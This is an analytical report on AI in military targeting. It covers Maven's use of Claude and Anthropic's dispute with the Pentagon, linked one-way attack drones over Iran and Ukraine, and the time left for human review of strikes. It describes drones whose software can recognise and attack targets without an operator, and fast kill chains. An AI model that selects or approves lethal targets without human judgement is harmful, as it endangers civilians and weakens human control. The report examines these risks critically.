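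The aircraft example still involves two people, and the pilot may see something that headquarters missed. If software sent the target straight to a one-way attack drone, approving the target would be the last human decision unless someone called the drone off over its satellite link.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The language model inside Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see what the military did with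 Claude. The order is also the best account of how the dispute developed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous ones. In a public statement of 26 February 2026, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

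Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that takes humans out of the loop entirely, so his restriction would not have affected Maven's ordinary work. Claude could have continued summarising intelligence and suggesting courses of action for hundreds of strikes a day, as long as a person approved them, however briefly. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

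The Pentagon argued that the law and the military chain of command, not a supplier, should set the limits. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If so, his irritation is understandable, because commanders would not want to make such a call during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

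On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused, saying that the Pentagon's latest draft "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns, as Fortune reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

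On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. According to news reports cited by CSIS, American forces still used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran during the phase-out. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

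Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though the judge said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, contrary to the Pentagon's argument that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government had also backed away from its claim about a hidden "backdoor". SpaceX, by contrast, can slow or cut a Starshield connection in the middle of a battle.

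Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it. That is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for labelling an American company a security risk and telling contractors to shun it. Michael said in early September that the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

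On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for its decision under the second law, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the judges had worried that Claude was an unpredictable "black box", while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges' worry is similar to Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. It also applies to any other language model, as the government had conceded in California.

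Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has looked for other suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, although CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would run inside Maven. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal, which is separate from Maven, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns. But OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed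 this layer as "safety theater".

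## Where have linked drones and AI targeting been used in war?

The best evidence so far comes from the 2026 war with Iran and Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply roads, but it is incomplete in both cases. Over Iran, American forces used both Maven and drones with satellite terminals, but it is unclear whether the two ever exchanged data. In Ukraine, an officer has described how his drones use satellite links and recognise trucks, but he would not discuss the intelligence work used to decide what his unit looks for.

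### LUCAS goes to war

American forces obtained an Iranian Shahed-136 and copied it, a US official says in TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran*. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, worked with the military to develop the copy, which is about three metres long. Until late 2025, the armed forces had publicly shown interest in such drones only as targets for tests and training. The government owns the design, so other manufacturers could build it, according to a Reuters report in The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026).

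The Pentagon showed the LUCAS drone to the press in July 2025. Less than five months later, Central Command announced in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) that it had a squadron of them in the region. The unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, had about two dozen troops. Central Command puts the price at about $35,000 per drone, while DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026) gives "$55,000 or less". The versions carry different equipment, which may explain the price difference. The reported range is 800 kilometres, less than half the Shahed's.

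LUCAS first flew in combat on 28 February 2026, and Central Command has said little about what it did. On 5 March a reporter asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, how effective the drones had been, and he called them "indispensable." Asked what kinds of targets they had struck, he replied, "Good ones" (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*). In April a spokesman confirmed to DefenseScoop that LUCAS had taken part in another night of strikes, but would not give the number of drones, the types of target or the launch sites.

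The trade publication Army Recognition, drawing on open reporting, describes the LUCAS drones used in the opening phase as ground-launched and aimed mainly at fixed targets, such as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences and launch sites for missiles and drones. If that is right, most of them could have carried out their strikes without a satellite link.

Some of the drones carried terminals anyway, and an analyst's note in OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, identifies one terminal as an apparent Starlink antenna. During development, the Pentagon had paired the drone with Starlink or Starshield, and also with equipment from Viasat, another satellite company. In early March, Reuters could not establish which system the drones were using over Iran. The later dispute about terminal prices suggests they used SpaceX's, though some may have used Viasat's.

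### Who carried out the 900 strikes?

One-way attack drones were only part of the war's opening strikes. According to a Central Command release carried by Seapower (2026), the first hours involved precision munitions launched from air, land and sea, and "additionally" one-way attack drones. Defense One (2026) reports that bombers and stealth fighters were among the aircraft that struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. GovCIO Media & Research's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* wrongly credits the LUCAS drone with all 900 strikes in the 12-hour opening wave, citing Central Command.

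Evidence about production and launch rates also counts against the claim. The GovCIO article itself puts SpektreWorks' initial production contract at $30 million, which would buy about 860 drones at $35,000 each. To launch 900 in 12 hours, a task force of two dozen people would have had to launch one every 48 seconds. DefenseScoop reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said LUCAS was not in mass production before the war.

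The figure of 900 seems to come from Fox News. Its correspondent Jennifer Griffin wrote that US forces had carried out about 900 strikes from land, air and sea, "including drones", according to RBC-Ukraine's *US massive operation*. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) also cites Fox News but attributes the strikes to American and Israeli forces together. Griffin's version is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the source and TWZ also attributes almost 900 strikes to the US military alone. None of these accounts gives the number of drone strikes, and Cooper called the number of one-way drones "countless".

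### Did Maven send targets to LUCAS?

There appears to be no public evidence that a LUCAS drone ever received a target from Maven during flight. The closest public statement came from Cooper after the first strikes. He said that AI war planning had let his forces identify and engage targets at "the speed of thought", and then that his drone task force had launched one-way attack drones for the first time. He did not say that the AI planning had supplied the drones' targets.

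A source who knew the programme told Reuters that the drones were controlled by an "orchestrator", software from a startup called Noda that lets troops control several uncrewed systems at once. The Reuters report does not mention Maven, but the orchestrator and Maven may well be able to exchange data, and the Pentagon probably wants them to.

A target could have travelled from Maven to a LUCAS by several routes:

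- Planners pick a command post in Maven, and the drone crew loads its coordinates before launch.
- An operator reads a new position off Maven's map while the drone is in the air and enters it into the control software by hand.
- Maven passes the new position to the control software automatically once someone has approved the target, much as Palantir described for the aircraft in its trials.

The first route is quite likely because American forces used Maven heavily in this war and the drones reportedly flew mostly at fixed targets. The other two are technically plausible, but nobody has shown publicly that they happened. The evidence therefore supports saying that American forces used LUCAS and Maven in the same campaign, but a direct connection between them in flight is an inference. The difference matters for anyone near the target, because a planner who loads coordinates before launch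 can check them for as long as the plan allows, while an operator who changes the target in flight has to finish checking before the drone gets there.

The role of AI on board LUCAS is also unclear. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, senators asked Major General Steve Marks, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, how the drones used AI. He said he would have to answer in a classified setting. "We need a clear answer on this," said Senator Mark Kelly, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reports that LUCAS can finish its route even if the enemy jams it and can carry out a lethal strike without human oversight.

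Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and she doesn't share the senators' worry. She told the newspaper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", though parts of it have autonomous capabilities. She is right about the abilities the Pentagon has acknowledged. If a drone keeps flying towards coordinates that a person chose, its software hasn't selected a target, no matter how the drone copes with jamming. Central Command's phrase "designed to operate autonomously" may refer only to this kind of flight. But Marks refused to answer in public, so it is unclear whether some versions can do more.

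### The Army's plans

The Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command in 2026, according to a 4 November statement in Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The statement doesn't break the total down by model, so some may not be LUCAS. Deliveries to the Pacific and Europe are to follow.

In those regions the Army wants to launch LUCAS at warships and ballistic missiles, as Trevithick and Altman report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (2026). The satellite link would matter far more against warships than it did against command posts, because ships move. If a crew launches the drone at a ship 400 kilometres away, the flight takes almost three hours at 137 km/h, the cruising speed of the related target drone. In that time, a ship steaming at 20 knots (37 km/h)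 could move nearly 110 kilometres. Someone would have to send the drone new positions during the flight, or its onboard software would have to find the ship.

New positions would have to come from satellites, aircraft or other ships, and a system like Maven is built to combine such data. So the direct connection missing from the record of the Iran war would be almost necessary in the Pacific. The Army also plans to give LUCAS software that lets one operator supervise several drones, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* (2026).

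### Ukraine's hunt for trucks

Ukraine has been using linked drones against moving targets since early 2026. The fullest account comes from an anonymous officer in charge of drones for the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. He says Azov developed the method.

He reasons from how an army moves supplies. At the front line, a soldier carries them in a backpack. Further back they travel by car, then by truck, then in long-haul trailers and finally by rail, so a drone that strikes deeper destroys more cargo with each hit. A car near the front may carry 40 litres of fuel, he says, and a tanker far behind it several tons. Russia can defend a strip 50 kilometres deep fairly densely, but it can't defend every road within 300 kilometres that way.

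Ukraine already had missiles and long-range drones that could reach such roads, but they were expensive and scarce. Azov instead modified cheap drones, including the Hornet, which is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. A Hornet costs about $6,000, has a two-metre wingspan and carries 4.5 kilograms, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an investigation by the French broadcaster France 24, republished by Modern Ghana.

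The standard Hornet was built for ranges of up to 50 kilometres. Azov's technicians changed its propulsion and added Starlink, and the officer says the modified drones now reach 250 kilometres. They began tests in early winter and flew the first combat missions in January or February. Azov has modified the Darts in the same way, as well as other models that the officer would not name. It also uses several links besides Starlink, which he kept secret because the Russians had not yet captured a drone that carried them.

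For these attacks, commanders divide a road into sections and assign one to each unit. Intelligence staff decide which targets take priority, such as a certain type of vehicle carrying a certain type of cargo. Each unit then sends drones to its section "in hunting mode", and the operator and the onboard software both look for vehicles that fit. Sometimes one drone watches the target while another hits it.

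In this routine, intelligence staff describe a type of truck before the drone takes off, but nobody chooses a particular one. Their description is close to what the ICRC calls a target profile. The operator watching the video may be the first, and perhaps the only, person to see the actual vehicle. Civilians presumably also drive on the roads from Rostov to Mariupol and Donetsk, so their safety depends heavily on how carefully that operator looks.

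### Who decides on a Hornet strike?

The officer said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, because his unit does not want to rely too much on AI. He also said that the software can recognise and attack a vehicle without an operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once. When the interviewer pressed him, he classed Azov's practice as "man in the loop" and said that his corps' policy was to leave the decision exclusively to the operator. That is stricter than his earlier "usually", and he did not say what happens when the link fails during an attack.

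His account deserves a good deal of weight because he runs the drones himself and volunteered that the process can work without a person, which someone concerned only with his unit's image might have left out. But he speaks for one corps, and outsiders can't check how often an operator actually made the decision.

In many videos that Ukrainian units publish, a red square appears around a truck and the drone dives at it. The square shows that software had marked the truck, but not whether an operator had already approved the attack. Perennial Autonomy would not comment to France 24 on how the drone is piloted, and the Ukrainian army did not reply to the broadcaster's questions. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that a Hornet can select a truck by itself even without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI in the drone's operation was still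 unclear.

Russian troops seem to believe that recognition software is being used to find their trucks. Photographs in TWZ's interview show Russian military trucks with white zebra stripes or swirling leaf patterns, apparently painted on by their crews to confuse the software. The photographs don't show who approves the strikes.

### Ten thousand Hornets

The campaign has grown quickly. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its mid-range strikes (those beyond 20 kilometres) between February and April. France 24 examined 13 videos of drone strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front. In September, a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in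 Russia strikes*, 2026).

Outside observers can see only a small part of this. Analysts counted 130 mid-range strikes on logistics vehicles in May, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. The Janes figure works out at more than 3,300 Hornets a month, about 25 times as many. Both numbers can be right because the analysts counted only strikes on supply vehicles that they found evidence of, while the Janes source counted drones used, including any that missed or were shot down. The source also mentioned targets inside Russia, whereas Azov looks for targets mostly in occupied Ukraine, and the periods differ. Still, the larger figure comes from a single unnamed source, and nobody outside the Ukrainian forces could reconstruct it from published videos.

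The claim that most strikes used AI is also ambiguous. "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that software only guided the drone on its final approach to a truck an operator had picked, or that the software picked the truck itself. The Janes figure does not separate the two. The Azov officer says both are possible but the first is normal, so it would be a mistake to report 10,000 autonomous strikes, or even 5,000.

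Janes also cites a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, as saying that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets autonomously on pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. This doesn't independently confirm AI targeting, since a drone can follow a pre-programmed route without image recognition.

In the RSIS commentary, Wong Yee Fay argues that AI guidance makes drones immune to jamming because they no longer need a link to an operator. The technology may allow that, but Azov fitted Starlink to drones that could already recognise trucks, so it evidently still values a link. Jamming may also matter less than the argument implies, since the Azov officer estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about a tenth of the effort to stop drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns posted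 every 50 metres along the most important roads.

The officer declined to explain how the intelligence side works, so it is unclear what software, if any, supports the hunt. The intelligence staff who set Azov's priorities may well use Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, but his account does not show a central system assigning a particular truck to a particular drone.

### Russia, Iran and others

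Russia began linking its attack drones before the Hornet campaign. Shahed wreckage from December 2023 contained SIM cards and modems like those in mobile phones, according to *HESA Shahed 136*, an encyclopedia article. Russia has flown other Shaheds by direct radio so that pilots can chase moving targets, according to The War Zone. The first victims of these drones included the mobile crews that Ukraine sends to shoot down drones, according to a post The War Zone reproduced.

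Evidence of satellite links on Russian drones built up more slowly. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Shaheds shot down as early as 2024 may have carried Starlink terminals. It also cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, who reported that Russian operators appeared to be steering Shaheds near Kropyvnytskyi by live video. He inferred a satellite link because the relay drones needed for long-range radio control were absent. SpaceX's whitelist interrupted this use of Starlink in February 2026.

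Live video implies a person at the controls, so these drones are evidence of linked attacks but not of AI targeting. Russia's Lancet-3, a smaller loitering munition, is the reverse case. Its image-processing module can seek and track objects by itself, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. This capability doesn't establish how often Russian crews let the munition choose a target.

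Iran may have used a satellite link in 2023. According to a British report to the UN Security Council, a version of the Shahed-136 hit moving ships in the Gulf of Oman that year, and investigators found a SIM card for the Iridium satellite phone network in the debris. A drone with fixed coordinates would probably have missed a moving ship, so these drones probably had a sensor that locked on to the ship, an operator who could correct their course, or both. The SIM card makes an operator plausible, but it is weak evidence, and nothing in the report suggests that the drones used AI.

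There is little evidence on whether Israel or China has used linked drones and AI targeting in war. Israel has software that proposes targets and decades of experience with loitering munitions. The War Zone thinks it "likely" that Israel drew on that experience against Iranian missile launchers and air defences in June 2025, but this is a guess about the weapons, not the software. Chinese companies have shown several drones that closely resemble the Shahed, but the reports cover tests, displays and advertised performance, not combat.

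The table compares the main cases. "Approves" refers to the last human decision before the strike.

| Case | Link | Location of the AI | Who approves | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS over Iran, 2026 | Satellite terminals on some drones | Maven at headquarters; any AI on board is classified | Presumably a commander before launch; changes in flight are undocumented | Strong for use in the same campaign; no public proof of a direct connection |
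| Azov's Hornets, 2026 | Starlink and undisclosed links | On board | Normally the operator, though the software can attack alone | Fairly strong, but from one anonymous officer |
| Ukraine's Hornets overall, summer 2026 | Varies by unit | On board | Unclear | One unnamed source for the numbers and for AI use |
| Russian Shahed types, since 2023 | Mobile networks, radio, some Starlink | None documented for these attacks | A pilot watching video, or a planner before launch | Strong for mobile modems, moderate for Starlink |
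| Iranian drone in the Gulf of Oman, 2023 | Possibly Iridium | None documented | Unknown | Weak; rests on a SIM card |

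## How much time is left for a human decision?

A general who says that AI has made targeting faster may mean that his staff spend less time on each target or that they get through more targets in a day. Neither figure shows the deadline for deciding on a particular target, which is the moment it moves, fires or goes out of sight.

Suppose a team needs four minutes to review a target. If it gets one target an hour, it has time to recheck the evidence and ask for another picture. If it gets fifteen, it is busy for the whole hour, and any doubtful case delays the next one. And if a missile launcher is about to drive off in three minutes, a four-minute review is too long no matter how few targets the team has. Software can shorten the review, but it also tends to find more targets, which gives the team more to review. It has little influence on the deadline, which depends mostly on the launcher's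 crew.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds on average. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the total at a briefing on 2 March 2026 (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026).

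If several teams worked in parallel, each had more than 86 seconds per target. For example, 20 teams working around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target. With five teams it would have been seven minutes, and with a hundred almost two and a half hours. But if one commander had to approve every target personally, he would have had 86 seconds for each, however many teams worked under him.

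The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets over 38 days. Central Command's running totals show how the pace changed during that period. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) more than 11,000, and the 6 April edition of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) more than 13,000. The rates in the table are approximate because these totals are rounded.

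| Period | Targets | Per day | One target every | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 417 | 3.5 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 313 | 4.6 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 222 | 6.5 minutes | 130 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |

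The deadlines probably got tighter even as the daily rate fell by more than three-quarters. On 31 March Caine said his forces were switching to more and more dynamic targets. Hegseth told the same briefing that the night before, pilots had struck 200 targets assigned to them in flight, in addition to the planned ones, according to Iran Watch's transcript. About 4,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets were dynamic. If staff numbers stayed the same, an analyst in early April had on average more than four times as long per target as on the first day, but the target was more likely to be gone before the analyst finished the review.

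### What the averages leave out

Planners did much of the thinking before the operation began. Caine said it followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. A command post that planners had studied since 2024 counts once in the first day's total, and the 86 seconds include none of that earlier work.

The number of targets struck is also an imperfect measure of the number of decisions. Caine said US forces delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in the first two days. By 5 March they had struck a little over 2,000 targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), so a single approval may often have covered ten weapons or more. But a base counted as one target can contain a dozen buildings, and someone should look at each of them. The totals also leave out proposals that staff rejected, even though rejecting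 them takes time. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how many of them had to agree.

Reviews can be very short even when the workload leaves time for longer ones. Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, the software that proposed people as targets in Gaza. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Even 90 reviews of that length would take only half an hour. He may have had other duties, but the number of targets alone did not force him to stop after 20 seconds. He said he had become "a stamp of approval", and he spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man.

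The worst known error of the Iran campaign also fits poorly with the idea of an officer rushing to make a decision. On the first day, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. A school can't move, so the only deadline for deciding whether to strike it was the date of the attack.

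In earlier wars, staff had spent weeks or months checking such sites against current information. Before this war, they had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports.

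Haste probably contributed to the problem, but it doesn't seem to have been the only cause. If "a matter of days" meant five, and 20 teams worked 12-hour shifts, each team had more than an hour per target. That is plenty of time to notice painted walls and a sports ground on a recent satellite image, if someone is assigned to check one. Nobody had corrected the entry in the nine quiet years before, either.

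### Two flights of the same drone

A slow drone's flight gives people time that the strike rate doesn't measure. A one-way attack drone flying 600 kilometres, which is within the reported range of LUCAS, would take about three and a quarter hours at 185 km/h. That speed is close to the maximum for the target drone related to LUCAS. At the target drone's cruising speed of 137 km/h, the flight would take almost four hours and 25 minutes. A jet-powered Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h would take one hour.

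The table shows two hypothetical flights at 185 km/h. Both drones have a satellite link and take off for the same command post. In the right-hand column, a surveillance drone finds a missile launcher on the way.

| Time after launch | Command post approved in advance | Launcher found during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Staff can check the site for days | Nobody knows where the launcher is |
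| 0:00 | 600 km to go | 600 km to go, towards the command post |
| 1:00 | 415 km to go; more than two hours left to call off the attack | The same |
| 3:00 | 45 km to go; almost 15 minutes left | The launcher appears 15 km from the attack drone, and the operator turns towards it |
| 3:01 | Almost 14 minutes left | An analyst has opened the pictures; the commander and legal adviser start their review |
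| 3:04 | More than 10 minutes left | Last comfortable moment to call off the attack |
| 3:05 | Almost 10 minutes left | Impact |
| 3:15 | Impact | |

When the target is the command post, the link gives the commander three more hours to change his mind. He may need them, because his approval is hours old by the time the drone arrives. If the drone takes off at five in the morning, it arrives at a quarter past eight, when an office that was empty at the time of the decision may have filled with clerks and visitors. The extra time protects those people only if somebody keeps watching the building and headquarters doesn't just move on to the next proposal once it has approved the target.

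The commander has about three minutes to decide whether to attack the launcher, and can make that decision only because of the link. The link also lets the operator turn the drone at once and leave the decision to attack for later, since a change of course does no harm in itself. If the drone can circle, the review can continue until the launcher moves or fires, or until the drone runs low on fuel. If no answer comes because the connection is interrupted or the commander is undecided, a drone that attacks unless someone stops it will strike, while one that needs confirmation will not, and the attacker will lose it.

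An operator who has minutes to decide earlier in the flight may still have only seconds at the end. At 185 km/h a drone covers 51 metres a second, so if a bus beside the launcher first becomes visible from a kilometre away, the operator has less than 20 seconds to notice it, recognise it and send the command.

The 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran don't show how such decisions work with drones, because Hegseth was describing pilots, who could look at the target themselves before releasing a weapon. According to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026), Caine said forces had "immediately addressed" these targets, but he gave no times.

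### Hours into seconds

The most quoted claim about speed in this war comes from Admiral Cooper of Central Command, who said in a video on 11 March that advanced AI could cut work that once took hours, or even days, to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports both this claim and the sentence before it, in which he promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He was talking about sifting data, and did not say that anyone approved a strike in seconds. He also did not name the processes or systems.

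Vision of Humanity takes Cooper's words as apparent confirmation that the US military had reached its goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. But the fact that a search takes seconds doesn't show how many decisions a headquarters makes in an hour. On the busiest day of the war for which there is a figure, US forces struck about 42 targets an hour. They may have considered and rejected many more, but Cooper didn't say so.

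Britain's claims are more specific. ASGARD is a British Army network that connects sensors to weapons and uses AI to identify targets, rank them and suggest what to strike them with. Soldiers tested a prototype in Estonia in May 2025, four months after the army awarded the contracts. "What took hours, now takes minutes," said General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, in the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. At the press presentation that July, a senior officer told reporters, including Janes, that the digital targeting chain now takes "seconds or minutes". According to *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026), the robot maker ARX claimed a tenfold acceleration in November 2026, after one of its ground vehicles had fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya. That figure means little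 without a baseline, and a company has an incentive to choose one that makes its product look good.

Walker gave better numbers in a speech the British Army published as *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025* (2025). In a different trial, Project Convergence, a corps headquarters (the staff that commands several divisions) combined three pieces of software. The time to engage a single target fell from 16 minutes to four, and the number of targets per day rose tenfold. According to Vision of Humanity, an American air commander aimed in 2000 to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes", a mark it says armed forces passed long ago. But the British corps seems to have reached it only recently, and in an exercise.

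Walker said in the same speech that ASGARD comes with one-way weapons that can strike more than 250 kilometres away. A drone as slow as the one in the timelines needs 80 minutes to fly 250 kilometres. Cutting the decision from several hours to several minutes greatly shortens such an attack. A further cut from four minutes to one saves less than four percent of the total time, but removes three-quarters of the time a person has to find a mistake.

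### What a slow decision costs

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A launcher that gets away can fire again, and in the early days of the war Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, many of them at neighbouring countries. By 10 March, according to Caine, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90%. Quick decisions on launchers may well have contributed, but it's hard to say how much, because planned strikes on depots and Iran's shrinking stocks would also have reduced the attacks.

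Delay is also dangerous for the attacker. In Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, a former participant describes how F-16 pilots in earlier wars in the Middle East sometimes circled for hours while they waited for permission to release a weapon. If the enemy shoots down the surveillance drone tracking a target during such a wait, the search starts again. Headquarters are also targets, and an officer whose command post may come under fire in ten minutes will not see a twenty-minute review as the safe choice. *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), a report in the British Army's magazine Soldier on an ASGARD exercise held beneath central London, argues that the force that decides fastest will survive.

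Speed can also make a strike more accurate. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 16 kilometres in the 16 minutes that the British corps used to need, and four kilometres in the four minutes it needs now. A more recent position means a smaller area to search for the lorry and a lower risk of hitting a similar vehicle. This is the most convincing argument that speed protects civilians, but it applies only to moving targets, so an approval ten minutes sooner would not have made anyone at the Minab school safer.

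The Ministry of Defence says that ASGARD improved precision in the Estonian trial, but it gives no figures. Supporters of military AI also point out that such systems store large amounts of data that investigators can later examine, according to RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026). If investigators do examine the data, that may help to prevent future mistakes.

### More checking or more strikes?

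Whether faster software leads to more careful strikes depends on what people do with the time it saves. In a speech the British Army published as *Chief of the General Staff* (2026), Walker said that a corps planning cycle had shrunk from 72 hours to one, and joked that he did not know what the staff would do with the other 71. His next sentence suggests that the time may go toward more strikes. He said a corps that used to strike 24 targets a day could now strike ten times as many, limited only by its supply of munitions.

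On a rough calculation from his figures, a corps that handles 24 targets a day, one at a time and at 16 minutes each, has 44 minutes free between targets. At 240 targets a day and four minutes each, it has two minutes. The figures come from two speeches about different exercises, and a real headquarters works on several targets at once. But if each target takes a quarter of the time and there are ten times as many, the total work is still two and a half times as large, so the extra targets take up all the time the software saved and some of the time that was previously free.

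American leaders have talked about speed in much the same way. After visiting the troops, Hegseth said they all wanted "everything faster" (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*). He said they also asked for more bombs and more targets, but he mentioned no requests for more time to check. His speech was not a survey of the troops' views, but officers learn from such speeches what their superiors will praise.

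Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the military use of AI, warns that even a 1% failure rate at 1,000 targets a day could mean ten incidents that harm civilians each day. The 1% is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to any rate. If a corps strikes 24 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes about one wrong strike every two days. If better software then halves the error rate to 1%, but the corps now strikes 240 targets a day, it makes 2.4 wrong strikes a day, five times as many as before.

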